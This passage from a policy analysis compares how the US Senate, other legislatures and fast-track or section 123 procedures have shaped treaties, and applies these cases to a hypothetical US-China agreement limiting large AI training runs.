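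The Domestic Policy Council passed the same points on to President Ronald Reagan, including the Senate's 50% figure. Its memo set out three options for the further cut of 30%:

- The State Department and the EPA wanted it to happen automatically unless two-thirds of the protocol's members voted to stop it.
- Six other agencies wanted it to happen only if a majority of members voted for it.
- The Commerce Department, the Interior Department and the science office wanted no further cut scheduled.

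Reagan chose the automatic cut, which only two agencies supported. Together with the earlier 20% cut, it equaled the reduction the Senate had requested.

This doesn't show that the Senate changed Reagan's mind. He was still undecided at a meeting on 18 June, but by 24 June he had sided with the State Department on every disputed point. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) calls what happened in between "something of a mystery". It emphasises the influence of Secretary of State George Shultz and a study by the president's economic advisers, which put the benefits of a freeze and a 20% cut at about 100 times the cost. It also mentions the Iran-Contra hearings, which had weakened conservatives in the administration. Shultz had warned of new legislation in a letter dated 1 June, before the Senate voted, so the resolution probably strengthened an argument he was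 already making. Foreign pressure had similarly helped one side of a divided government at Bonn in 1978.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, which required a freeze on CFCs, a 20% cut by 1994 and another 30% cut by 1999. Reagan sent it to the Senate on 21 December (Reagan Library, 1987). The Senate approved it by 83 votes to 0 on 14 March 1988, after two minutes of debate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone*.

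The protocol gave senators less than they had asked for. Its larger cut was not due until 1999, and it set no date for eliminating CFCs, although governments later tightened it and, at Kigali in 2016, extended it to other chemicals. But because the senators had made a request rather than set a condition, they could vote for a weaker text without contradicting themselves. In the Byrd-Hagel resolution ten years later, senators named terms without which the United States should not sign. Senators who wanted inspections of the largest AI training runs would likewise have to choose between requesting them and refusing any agreement that lacked them.

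The protocol won every vote cast, so it clearly would have passed without the resolution. The early vote could have helped only by strengthening the terms, and whether it did depends on how much weight Reagan gave it.

### The test-ban law of 1992 and the treaty the Senate rejected

Russia had stopped testing nuclear weapons by 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin wanted the United States to do the same. President George H. W. Bush refused. On 4 June the House voted for a one-year halt by 237 to 167, as the League of Conservation Voters records. The Senate passed a more ambitious version on 3 August, by 68 votes to 26. The League of Conservation Voters' *Nuclear Testing Ban* summarises its terms:

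- All American tests would stop for nine months.
- Over the following three and a quarter years, the government could conduct up to 15 tests to check the safety and reliability of existing weapons.
- Testing would end after 30 September 1996 unless the former Soviet states tested after that date.

The Senate's text, in the Congressional Record, also required the president to report every year on a plan to achieve a multilateral ban by the same deadline. Bush had threatened a veto, but on 2 October he signed a large spending bill that contained the final version. The final version allowed testing to resume after the deadline if any foreign country tested.

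The law did more than the resolutions of 1943, 1948 and 1987, because it changed what the United States could do. It probably helped the negotiations. President Bill Clinton kept the halt in place, talks on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in 1994, and the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, six days before the American deadline. It bans all nuclear test explosions and sets up an international monitoring system. By the autumn of 1999, 155 countries had signed it, according to *How The US Senate Rejected CTBT Ratification* (Kimball, 1999).

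Senate support had been weakening for some time. In June 1996, during negotiations on the treaty, Republican Jon Kyl and Democrat Harry Reid, whose home state of Nevada has the main test site, proposed relaxing the 1992 limits. The White House objected that China, the last country still testing, was about to stop, according to a letter in the Congressional Record (1996).

On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes for and 51 against (Voteview, *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325*, 1999). The treaty needed 66 votes from the 99 senators who voted yes or no. It would have failed even under a simple majority rule, so the two-thirds rule can't explain the defeat.

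The timing of the final vote contributed to the defeat of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. Swan (1999) reported in *Senate-Test Ban Vote* that Clinton had asked for a postponement and some Republicans were willing to agree. Leaders of both parties tried to put the treaty off, most likely until 2001, but their deal collapsed hours before the vote, according to the USIS Washington File's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999). A delay would have left the treaty pending, although it wouldn't by itself have supplied the 18 votes the treaty lacked.

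Most of the senators who defeated the treaty didn't want to resume testing. International Information Programs' *Republicans Want Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1999) found a consensus among them that the American halt should continue and that the Senate could approve a test-ban treaty in the future. They could hold both positions because Congress can repeal a domestic law whenever it has the votes, while the treaty would have bound the United States indefinitely and relied on international monitoring to catch other countries that cheated. The 1992 vote, like the Turkish parliament's vote in February 2003, covered only part of what the legislature would later have to decide.

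### Why support lasted in three cases and not in the fourth

In these four cases, how specific a resolution or law was doesn't explain whether it helped. The 1943 resolutions were very general and the ozone resolution named a percentage, yet the Senate approved both agreements. The content of a demand seems to matter more than its precision. In 1987 senators asked for a cut that was already in the draft agreement, so American negotiators could get it. But in the Byrd-Hagel resolution, senators insisted on commitments from developing countries that American negotiators couldn't get. The 1992 law was the most exact, with a deadline and a maximum number of tests, but it specified what the United States would do and didn't set the terms on which senators would accept a treaty.

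The cases differ more clearly in whether the party whose votes were needed later had supported the early vote. Most House Republicans voted for Fulbright's resolution, and a Republican wrote the 1948 resolution. Nearly every senator who voted on the ozone resolution in 1987 supported it. In 1992, only 17 Republican senators voted to end nuclear tests and 23 voted against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate*. All but three of the Democrats who voted were in favour. The total of 68 was well over the two-thirds a treaty needs, but it depended on the Democrats keeping their seats. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty in 1999.

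The Senate took nine months to get from its early vote to its final vote on ozone, 13 months on the North Atlantic Treaty and almost 21 months on the UN Charter. None of these periods contained more than one congressional election. Seven years passed between the vote to end nuclear tests and the vote on the test ban treaty, which gave the treaty's supporters plenty of time to lose votes. There were four congressional elections in those years, and because a third of the Senate is up for election every two years, every seat came up at least once. India and Pakistan also tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which gave senators a new reason to doubt that a treaty would stop other countries from testing.

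A change in control of the Senate does not by itself undo an early vote. The Democrats took control between the Vandenberg resolution and the vote on the North Atlantic Treaty, and the treaty passed easily. But they belonged to the president's party and had supported the resolution. The Republicans who took control in 1995 opposed the president, and most had never endorsed a test ban. They could also decide whether and when the test ban treaty got a vote.

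The table sets these four cases beside the League and Kyoto.

| Early vote | Count | What it specified | Support | Time to final vote | Senate changed hands? | Final vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round Robin, March 1919 | No vote; 39 names in all | Rejection of one draft | Republicans only | 8 and 12 months | Yes, the same day | League treaty failed three times |
| Fulbright and Connally, 1943 | House 360–29, Senate 85–5 | A general aim | Both parties | 21 months after the Senate's vote | No | UN Charter approved, 89–2 |
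| Vandenberg, June 1948 | 64–4 | Principles for an alliance | Both parties | 13 months | Yes | North Atlantic Treaty approved, 82–13 |
| Ozone, June 1987 | 80–2 | A cut of at least 50% | Both parties | 9 months | No | Montreal Protocol approved, 83–0 |
| Nuclear tests, August 1992 | 68–26 | A deadline for American tests | Mostly Democrats | 7 years | Yes | Test-ban treaty rejected, 48–51 |
| Byrd-Hagel, July 1997 | 95–0 | Conditions for signing | Both parties | No final vote | No, up to when Clinton left office | None |

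Six cases are too few to show which of these differences matters most. All three successes had both support from both parties and a short wait, so the table can't show whether either would have been enough alone. The League failed despite a short wait, and support from both parties didn't help Kyoto, where the two parties had agreed on what to reject. The cases also differ in subject, and replacing a chemical when industry already has some substitutes is much easier than promising to fight a war.

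All six cases are also American. Parliaments where the government normally has a majority may behave quite differently, and Martin's European evidence is more about regular participation than single votes.

The selection of cases probably makes early votes look more important than they are. Historians write about the Vandenberg resolution because NATO followed it. Congress passes many resolutions on foreign affairs, and most of those that led to nothing are forgotten. A fair test would take every early vote on an agreement under negotiation and compare the outcomes with those of similar agreements on which no legislature voted early.

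Even with that test, it would be hard to separate the effect of a vote from the effect of the support that made the vote possible, because sponsors and party leaders prefer to hold votes they expect to win. The proposal to halt nuclear tests had 52 co-sponsors in the Senate a month before it passed, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992), so it was already clear that a majority of senators wanted to stop testing.

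## Can a legislature promise a quick vote in exchange for setting the aims?

Senators can use a resolution like Byrd-Hagel to tell negotiators what they want, but it doesn't oblige the president to submit an agreement or the Senate to vote on one. Under a fast-track law, Congress sets the aims early and in return promises a quick vote on the finished text. The United States has approved most of its free trade agreements this way. For nuclear exports, Congress went further and wrote the required terms into a permanent law. An agreement that meets those terms takes effect unless Congress stops it.

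### The half-finished trade deal of 1967

From 1934, Congress let presidents cut tariffs within limits it set in advance, without a further vote. The Trade Expansion Act of 1962 granted this authority for five years, and the United States used it in the Kennedy Round, trade talks among 46 countries that began in Geneva in 1964. An American negotiator signed the results on 30 June 1967, a few hours before the authority expired. Without that deadline the talks might have continued indefinitely, according to *New Order and New Stresses*, a history of American trade policy in the period. Tariffs on industrial goods fell by about 35% on average, and the American cuts took effect by executive order.

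The negotiators had also agreed to change two American rules that were not tariffs. They promised to abolish the American Selling Price, under which customs officers valued certain imports, mainly chemicals, at the higher American price and so charged more duty. They also signed a code on dumping, which means selling goods abroad for less than at home. Under the code, a government could impose extra duties only if dumped goods were the principal cause of material injury to an industry. According to the Senate Finance Committee staff paper *The Antidumping Act of 1921 and the International Antidumping Code* (1968), American officials had until then acted on any injury that was more than trivial.

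The Senate had warned against such promises in 1966, when it resolved that negotiators should not agree to change any import restriction unless Congress had delegated the authority beforehand. The House never acted on the resolution. The Johnson administration later argued that the dumping code required no change in the law and so did not violate the resolution. The Tariff Commission, the agency that judged whether dumping had injured an industry, disagreed by three votes to two.

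In the spring of 1968 President Lyndon Johnson asked Congress to abolish the American Selling Price and approve the code. Industry representatives used the hearings to demand import quotas, and Congress ignored Johnson's request. That October it passed Public Law 90-634, which provided that the code would not restrict the Tariff Commission's work.

The Kennedy Round allows a rare comparison within a single deal. The tariff cuts, which Congress had authorised in advance, took effect, while the promises it had not authorised ran into trouble. But the lack of authority partly reflected existing opposition. The Senate Finance Committee's report on the 1962 act specified that the act was not meant to affect the antidumping law.

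### What each side promises

Congress created the fast-track procedure in the Trade Act of 1974. *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy* (Fergusson, 2015) traces it to a problem with the next round of trade talks, which would deal mainly with rules other than tariffs. Congress had authorised tariff cuts in advance by naming a range of percentages, but it could not do the same for changes to these other rules. Foreign governments had also told the Americans that they were unwilling to negotiate without some assurance that Congress would vote within a definite time. Congress renamed the procedure "trade promotion authority" in 2002, partly because "fast track" had a bad reputation.

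The president's duties in exchange for a quick vote have grown with each renewal. In 1974 the president mainly had to consult the relevant committees and give 90 days' notice before signing. Congress also sent ten of its members to advise the delegation. The most recent version, from 2015, set out a longer sequence of duties.

| When | What had to happen |
|---|---|
| At least 90 days before talks begin | The president notifies Congress |
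| During the talks | Negotiators consult the trade committees and accredited congressional advisers |
| At least 90 days before signing | The president gives notice of the intention to sign |
| 60 days before signing | The government publishes the text |
| Within 60 days after signing | The president lists the American laws that must change |
| No fixed date | The president sends Congress the final text and an implementing bill |
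| After the bill arrives | Both houses vote by a deadline, without amendments |

Congress also lists its negotiating objectives, such as protecting intellectual property or making other countries enforce their labour laws. An agreement only has to "make progress" toward these objectives, so it can qualify for the quick vote without achieving them all.

In return, Congress gives up its usual means of delay. If a committee misses its deadline, the bill advances anyway. Limits on debate prevent a filibuster, in which senators prolong debate until 60 of them vote to end it. A simple majority in each house is enough to pass the bill, as for any congressional-executive agreement.

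Congress cannot amend the bill once the president submits it, but the trade committees usually hold a "mock markup" beforehand, in which members propose changes to an unofficial draft. The president can ignore these proposals. For example, the Senate Finance Committee unanimously supported an amendment to the bill for a trade agreement with Oman, but the Bush administration left it out, and Congress passed the bill anyway.

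Consultation has also disappointed many of the people consulted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that trade officials consulted members and staff extensively between 2002 and 2007. But many congressional staff told the auditors that the meetings were more like briefings, came too late for them to influence the talks and sometimes didn't cover last-minute changes to the text.

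### How Congress can take the promise back

Each grant of fast track expires. Congress has often let the president extend it on request unless either house objects, which gives opponents a vote during the talks. President George H. W. Bush asked for two more years in March 1991, when world trade talks were running late and Mexico had requested negotiations on what became the North American Free Trade Agreement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Fast-Track Legislative Procedures for Trade Agreements*, members proposed resolutions to refuse the extension, but these failed and it went ahead.

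If the president fails to consult properly, the two houses can jointly withdraw the procedure. Under the 2015 law, either house could also withdraw it for its own proceedings.

Either house can also change its rules. In April 2008 President George W. Bush submitted a trade agreement with Colombia that House leaders did not want to consider. The House voted 224 to 195 to suspend the deadlines for that agreement, although the ban on amendments would still have applied. Congress did not approve it until October 2011, almost five years after the two countries signed it. According to a VoxEU column on the politics of negotiating authority, American trade policy looked more and more like a "one-level game", in which Congress paid little attention to other countries or to America's reputation.

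Under fast track, a foreign government can therefore expect a vote only as long as the majority in each house is willing to hold one, and it can't rely on the procedure as it could on a contract.

### Every agreement passed, except the one nobody voted on

Congress has approved every agreement that a president submitted under fast track, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022). The first approval, a 1979 law, carried out the results of the Tokyo Round, the trade talks that followed the Kennedy Round. It also replaced the American Selling Price and repealed the old antidumping act, 12 years after Johnson's negotiators had promised changes to both. Congress later approved the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993 and its replacement in 2020. It has passed 17 laws to carry out major trade agreements since 1979, according to the Congressional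 Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024). At least one, for the agreement with Jordan, did not use fast track.

Some of these agreements would have passed without the promise of a quick vote. Fergusson notes that trade bills with broad support commonly win 60 votes in the Senate, enough to end a filibuster. But the 2005 agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic won only 55, so its opponents could have blocked it under ordinary rules.

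Fast track didn't always prevent changes to a signed agreement. After the Democrats won both houses in November 2006, they refused to advance several pending agreements until the Bush administration strengthened their labour and environmental provisions. The two sides reached an understanding on 10 May 2007, and American negotiators went back to Peru, which had signed its agreement a year earlier. Congress later obtained changes to the signed agreement with South Korea as well. Members didn't need to amend the bills, because they could threaten not to consider them. For a small country that wanted access to the American market, renegotiating was probably better than losing the deal. China would have less reason to accept new terms after signing an AI agreement, and it could ask for changes of its own.

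The Trans-Pacific Partnership strayed further from the promise, because the United States and 11 other countries had nearly finished negotiating the trade agreement before Congress set any objectives for it. Richard Trumka, the leader of the main American trade union federation, called the procedure "a true joke" because officials already claimed to have met objectives that did not exist, according to The New Republic's *Obama's Intraparty Trade Fight Has Officially Begun*. Congress granted fast track in June 2015 after a close fight in the House, and the 12 countries signed the agreement in February 2016.

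Fast track set a deadline for Congress to vote on the implementing bill but none for the president to send it. Barack Obama never sent it, because he lacked the votes and both main candidates to succeed him opposed the agreement. Donald Trump withdrew from the agreement in January 2017, less than two years after the early vote, and the other 11 countries later put most of it into force among themselves. Waits of that length had done no harm in the cases of 1943, 1948 and 1987, but none of them included a presidential election in which both main candidates opposed the agreement.

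The perfect record of approvals is therefore partly a result of which agreements presidents chose to submit. It shows that fast track can get an agreement through Congress once a president thinks the votes are there, but not how many agreements would have failed under ordinary rules.

### Why legislators give up the power to amend

Congress has found it hard to agree on the aims. Republican leaders and President Bill Clinton's administration both wanted to renew fast-track authority, but they could not agree on what it should require on labour and the environment, so Clinton went without it after April 1994. The House rejected a renewal in September 1998 by 243 votes to 180, and passed the 2002 version by only 215 to 212.

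Conconi, Facchini and Zanardi try to explain votes on fast track in *Fast track authority and international trade negotiations* (2012). In their model, some legislators represent places with many exporters and others represent industries that compete with imports. A vote for fast track lets the president represent the country, while a vote against it leaves that role to the majority in Congress, which could amend whatever the president brings home. An earlier version by Conconi and colleagues uses a two-country model of trade, so legislators must also consider how the other government will respond.

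The study then examined every vote that members of Congress had cast on fast track since 1974 and found strong support for the model's predictions. Legislators seem to consider who would bargain better for their constituents, as well as whether they themselves favour trade. The study explains which legislators vote to grant the authority, but not whether the authority leads to more or better agreements.

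The same reasoning may apply to AI. Suppose a senator wants a strict limit on training, the president wants a loose one and most of Congress wants something in between. The senator might deny the president fast track, hoping that the majority would amend the agreement to tighten the limit. But if China would reject any amendment, the senator would be choosing between a loose limit and none, and might do better to grant fast track.

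### The authority has lapsed

The 2015 law expired in July 2021, and neither Joe Biden nor Trump has sought a replacement, according to PolicyRisk. The rules for the quick vote are still in the Trade Act of 1974, but no president can use them for a new agreement until Congress authorises it again. Members now care more about recovering powers than lending them. A bill from July 2026, summarised by the Senate Finance Committee, would require Congress to approve tariffs that the president proposes under several existing laws. It would also clarify that binding trade agreements need congressional approval. After the Democrats won Congress in November, LeClercq (2026) argued in *Democrats won Congress. Now they must win back trade policy* that taking back power over tariffs would not be enough.

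A new trade authority would probably not cover a limit on AI training, because its objectives would concern trade. Congress could pass a separate law applying the fast-track procedure to an AI agreement. *‘Fast Track’ Benefits More Than Trade*, a 1997 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, argued for extending the procedure to other questions on which Congress was deadlocked, and traced similar procedures back to the 1930s.

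### Nuclear agreements that take effect unless Congress objects

The United States can't export a nuclear reactor or its fuel to another country without an agreement under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026) explains the section's nine conditions for countries without nuclear weapons. The partner must accept international inspections and promise not to use anything it receives for explosives or any other military purpose. It needs American consent before it enriches the material or passes it on. If the partner tests a nuclear device, the United States can demand everything back.

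Once the negotiators have a text, the president sends it to the foreign affairs committees of both houses with an assessment of whether it could help spread nuclear weapons. The president also sends a classified annex, which the State Department prepares in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence. Congress then has 90 days to review the agreement, 30 for consultation and 60 for a possible vote. The count includes weekends but not long recesses, and it restarts if a Congress ends before the 90 days are up.

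Under section 123, an agreement that meets all the conditions takes effect after the 90 days unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it and the resolution becomes law. The president can veto the resolution, and would presumably do so to protect an agreement the administration had negotiated. Opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. If every senator voted, 34 could sustain the veto and save the agreement, which is the same number needed to block a treaty.

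In the earlier example, the two-thirds rule set a ceiling of 6.7. Under a procedure like section 123, even a complete halt to training would survive, because half the legislators would accept it.

The president can also exempt an agreement from one of the conditions by determining that insisting on it would seriously harm American security or efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The agreement then takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it within the 60 days. The president can therefore still negotiate outside the terms that Congress wrote, but the resulting agreement will not take effect if Congress does nothing, as it otherwise would.

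Even with a general procedure in place, Congress passed special laws about China when enough members wanted them. It approved the first agreement with China in 1985, but barred export licences until the president certified that China would use the exports peacefully and reported on China's policies against the spread of nuclear weapons. After the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989, Congress suspended cooperation. President Clinton supplied the certification and a waiver in January 1998, and the agreement became usable that March, more than 12 years after Congress approved it. The second agreement, signed in April 2015, took effect that October and runs for 30 years.

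Section 123 sets minimum terms, and negotiators can ask for more. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates accepted stricter terms than the law required, which a State Department spokesman later called "the gold standard". Some experts have urged Congress to make every partner give up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, but the Atomic Energy Act still doesn't require this.

Nuclear exports are an easier subject than a limit on AI training, partly because the United States is offering technology that it can withhold and most of the conditions apply to the buyer. A limit on training would restrict American companies as well, so members of Congress would be less likely to let it take effect without a vote.

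### What an AI version might contain

The following versions are illustrations with invented numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes the full text of an example agreement, which drafters could use as a starting point for terms on training limits and chip monitoring. Congress is already considering the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bipartisan bill on the oversight of advanced AI chips, which Khawam discusses in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026). But the bill grew out of a dispute about exports to China, not about limits on training.

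| | Fast-track version | Version based on section 123 |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Progress toward an equal limit on both countries' largest training runs | The same compute threshold for both countries, as a required term |
| Minimum verification | Inspections that could detect a large hidden training run | Access for inspectors to chip and power records, but not to model weights |
| Access to secrets | Selected members read drafts and intelligence reports during the talks | Committees receive a classified assessment of how well inspectors could detect cheating |
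| Deadline | The president submits the text within 60 days of signing, and both houses vote within 90 days | The agreement takes effect after 90 days unless Congress passes a law against it |
| Expiry | The authority ends after three years, and either house can refuse an extension | Each agreement ends after five years unless the president submits it again |

The 60-day deadline in the fast-track version addresses the problem seen with the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States signed but Congress never voted on. The deadline would make it harder to leave a signed text waiting for years, though it would not force a president to join an agreement he opposes. Both versions expire much sooner than a 30-year nuclear agreement because a technical limit on AI could go out of date quickly.

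Congress could pass the fast-track version sooner, because members would only have to agree on aims. For the other version, they would have to settle the minimum terms before knowing what China would accept, so they might rule out an agreement they would later have approved. An exemption like the one in section 123 could avoid this problem. In the earlier example with two possible deals, a law that authorised only the modest one could still let the president submit the ambitious one for an ordinary vote, which would preserve the average value of 4.2.

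China would probably find the version based on section 123 more reassuring. Under fast track, a majority of one house can suspend the deadline, as the House did with the Colombia agreement. Under the section 123 version, opponents would have to pass a law over the president's veto. This also makes it less attractive to members who distrust the president. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will have Democratic majorities and face a Republican president who has spoken against "globalist regulation" of AI. It may fear that he would negotiate an agreement with weak inspections, and it would have little power to stop him once it had passed a law based on section 123.

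The version based on section 123 also needs domestic rules to enforce the agreement. The Atomic Energy Act already has a licensing system that lets the government enforce a nuclear agreement on American exporters. For an AI agreement that took effect without a vote, Congress would have to write the inspectors' right of entry into the law that allowed this or into an earlier one.

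## What can a legislature do while the talks are under way?

Under fast track or a law like section 123, Congress states its terms before the negotiators have a text. Once talks begin, legislators can still observe them, instruct their own government or threaten to reject the result. Observers mostly learn and advise. Instructions and threats can change an agreement's terms, but only if the other country can give the legislators what they want and believes they might block the agreement.

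### Senators at the arms talks

Between 1974 and 1979, three American presidents signed arms control treaties with the Soviet Union that the Senate had not approved by 1985. New talks were about to begin in Geneva, and the Senate's party leaders, Republican Bob Dole and Democrat Robert Byrd, wanted to avoid another failure. Byrd complained that the Foreign Relations Committee became expert on each treaty while most senators learned about it only after the negotiators had finished, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group*. On 3 January 1985 the Senate unanimously passed the resolution that led to the Arms Control Observer Group, which had 12 members, six from each party, including Dole and Byrd.

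The members took turns joining the American delegation. They could question the negotiators, give their opinions in confidence and meet Soviet delegates informally. In Washington the group held closed briefings for senators and staff, and some staff could read classified documents. But *Senate Arms Control Observers Hail Start of New Talks* (1985), a release from Senator Bob Dole's office, states that the senators would "not function as negotiators". In the office's earlier release, *Dole, Byrd Select Senate Observers for Arms Talks with Soviets* (1985), Senator Byrd said he hoped negotiators would hear senators' views "before final decisions on specific issues are made".

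The Senate later approved two major treaties with Moscow. The INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, passed by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. START, which cut long-range nuclear weapons, passed by 93 to 6 in 1992. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the group contributed, but acknowledges that its influence is hard to show because both parties valued arms control in those years. Each treaty had 27 more votes than it needed, so both would have passed even if all 12 members had voted no. The Federation also says every original member voted for both treaties, but Malcolm Wallop, a Republican on the first list of members, voted against INF.

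People who worked for these treaties remember the senators' involvement as useful. An American participant in the INF talks recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) that the negotiators kept a core group of well-informed senators engaged throughout to make ratification easier. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the observer group slowly created new support for arms control, as well as organising senators who already favoured it. Both accounts concern Senate votes, not the terms the Soviet Union accepted.

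Similar access achieved less in 2009 and 2010, when the United States and Russia negotiated New START. By then the Senate had renamed the group the National Security Working Group. The Obama administration briefed senators early, and about half of those it invited came, but only two travelled to the talks. Jon Kyl, the lead Republican on the treaty, used the meetings to look for weaknesses and attack them in front of colleagues. The Senate approved New START by 71 votes to 26, only six more than it needed. Of the 13 Republicans who voted for it, four belonged to the working group. Chuck Hagel had led the Senate's observers at Kyoto and likewise remained opposed to the protocol. Access can help determined opponents prepare their case as well as help senators who are open to an agreement understand it.

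The Senate could easily set up an observer group for AI talks with China because it needs no new law. It created its 1985 arms control observer group two months before the Geneva talks opened. Members could learn early how inspectors would measure a training run, a method few senators could judge from the finished text.

### Danish mandates and the Brexit vote

Denmark's parliament tells ministers what they may agree to, which goes further than observing. Since March 1973 the government has needed a mandate from parliament's European Affairs Committee before EU ministers meet on a matter of major significance, according to the Danish Parliament's *The European Affairs Committee*. The minister presents a negotiating position to the committee, where each party's share of seats matches its share in the whole chamber. The position counts as approved unless a majority opposes it. The government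 often has no majority of its own, so it needs other parties to tolerate its position but not to endorse it. If the talks move beyond the mandate, the minister can return for a new one.

The mandate binds only the Danish minister. The Local reported that the committee backed the acting employment minister, Mattias Tesfaye, in defending Denmark's system of collective wage bargaining against an EU directive on minimum wages. No single country could veto the directive, and the EU adopted it in 2022 even though Denmark voted against it. The directive doesn't force Denmark to introduce a legal minimum wage, but the Danish mandate alone can't explain that exemption, because Sweden has a similar system and wanted the same protection. Martin's evidence on Denmark is about how well it carried out EU agreements, not whether it won better terms. A mandate might have more effect in talks between only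 the United States and China, because either country could refuse the text.

In January 2019 the British House of Commons gave its government a much more public instruction. Prime Minister Theresa May had concluded an agreement on leaving the EU two months earlier, and MPs had just rejected it by 432 votes to 202. Many objected to the "backstop", which would have kept the whole United Kingdom in a customs union with the EU until the two sides found another way to avoid a hard border in Ireland. On 29 January MPs voted 317 to 301 for an amendment that offered to support the agreement if "alternative arrangements" replaced the backstop, according to the UK Parliament's *House of Commons debates Brexit next steps*. May said she would take this "mandate" to the EU and seek legally binding changes, according to the Irish Examiner's *Theresa May to seek backstop changes from EU*.

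In less than ten minutes, the EU refused to renegotiate, according to *Brexit result* (Stone, 2019). The Irish government also ruled out renegotiation that evening, DW reported. In March the EU gave May a legally binding assurance that it could not try to keep the United Kingdom in the backstop indefinitely, but the backstop stayed in the agreement. MPs rejected the agreement again, by 391 votes to 242.

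In October the EU agreed to replace the backstop in a new deal with May's successor, Boris Johnson. Northern Ireland would follow EU rules on goods and customs, and its assembly would vote from time to time on whether to keep most of these arrangements. The deal required checks on goods moving from Great Britain to Northern Ireland, which May had refused to accept. MPs got the change they had asked for in January, but only after a different prime minister made a concession the EU wanted. The new terms were close to those the EU had proposed in 2018.

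The January instruction was weak in two ways. First, MPs had named the clause they disliked without saying what should replace it. That night the Liberal Democrat leader, Vince Cable, called on May to explain what the "alternative arrangements" were (BBC News, 2019). Second, MPs also voted that evening, by 318 to 310, against leaving the EU without a deal. Brookings notes that this vote did not bind the government, but it gave the EU good reason to doubt that MPs would choose no deal over the backstop.

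### The European Parliament and the bank-data agreement

The European Parliament won changes more quickly in 2010 by rejecting an agreement. American counter-terrorism officials wanted records held by SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks. SWIFT had moved its European data off American servers, so the United States sought an agreement with the EU. EU governments approved an interim deal on 30 November 2009, one day before the Lisbon Treaty gave the Parliament a veto over such agreements.

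The Parliament wanted American officials to request specific data instead of receiving it in bulk, and Europeans to be able to challenge misuse in American courts. Governments expected its consent to be a formality, according to *The role of the European Parliament in international negotiations after Lisbon* (Ripoll Servent, 2014). The deal came into force on 1 February 2010, before the Parliament had voted, as the Greens/EFA group pointed out. On 11 February members rejected it by 378 votes to 196, according to Agence Europe's *Parliament throws out United States-EU Swift agreement* (2010).

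Both sides still wanted a permanent agreement. The European Commission, which now negotiated for the EU, consulted members of the Parliament before governments had seen a draft mandate. American officials invited leading members to Washington, and Vice President Joe Biden addressed the Parliament in May. The United States also threatened to make separate deals with individual EU countries, which would have left the Parliament with no influence over the terms.

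The negotiators finished in June, and the European Parliament's *EU/USA Agreement* (2010) records that members approved the result on 8 July by 484 votes to 109. It contained several new safeguards:

- American requests had to be as narrow as possible, and Europol, the EU's police agency, would check them.
- An EU official at the US Treasury would monitor how investigators used the data.
- The Commission would propose a way to extract the relevant data in Europe, so that bulk transfers could eventually end.

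Members did not get everything they had wanted. Bulk transfers continued, and the job went to Europol, which is not a court. One member said in the debate that this was "like putting a drunk in charge of the wine cellar", as reported in *Europees Parlement ziet wensen nieuwe SWIFT-verdrag grotendeels ingewilligd*. In 2013 the Commission decided not to propose the European extraction system.

The Parliament behaved much like the patient ratifier in Humphreys's model. But holding out for a better offer can also end an agreement. In 2012 the Parliament rejected the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, and nobody negotiated a replacement.

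### The Iran review law of 2015

In May 2015, while President Barack Obama's administration was negotiating a nuclear deal with Iran, Congress passed a law giving itself time to review any deal. Obama had not planned to ask Congress for approval, but Congress had imposed many of the sanctions he was offering to lift. The Senate passed the bill 98 to 1 and the House 400 to 25, according to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Corker's Bipartisan Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act Becomes Law*. Obama had threatened a veto. He backed down after the bill's sponsors shortened the review period and dropped a requirement that he certify that Iran was not supporting terrorism, as the U.S. Institute of Peace's *Congress Acts* explains.

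The *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* gave the president five days to send Congress any agreement, with an assessment of how well the United States could detect cheating. The president could not lift sanctions imposed by Congress during a review of 30 or 60 days. Congress could then approve the agreement, reject it or do nothing, and only a rejection that became law would stop the president from lifting the sanctions. Opponents would therefore need two-thirds of both houses to override a veto, as they would under section 123.

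The governments reached a deal on 14 July. *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal* (Davenport, 2015) reports that in September the House voted 269 to 162 against approving it. In the Senate, 58 members voted to end debate on a resolution rejecting the deal, but they needed 60, so the deal survived with the support of 42 senators. It would have failed if it had needed an ordinary majority, and as a treaty it would have fallen 25 votes short.

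The law's effect on how Congress dealt with the agreement is much clearer than its effect on the terms. *The Iranian Nuclear Negotiations as a Two-Level Game* (Hurst, 2016) attributes Obama's main concession, allowing Iran to keep enriching uranium, mostly to his fear that the alternative was war. Some Democrats said the law gave Congress no new leverage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate overwhelmingly approves bill to give Congress say in Iran agreement* (2015). In March, 47 Republican senators had written an open letter to Iran's leaders implying that Congress would not approve a deal. Hurst argues that the letter angered Democrats, whose votes the deal's opponents needed. Only four Democratic senators joined the opponents in September.

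Congress had probably affected the talks more in 2010. That May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to exchange some of its enriched uranium for reactor fuel. Both houses had already passed new sanctions bills by veto-proof majorities, and the new sanctions were certain to make Iran suspend negotiations. This was one reason Obama turned down the offer, although he also preferred sanctions once China and Russia had agreed to support them.

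### When negotiators change the terms

| Intervention | Power to block | Demand | Effect on terms |
|---|---|---|---|
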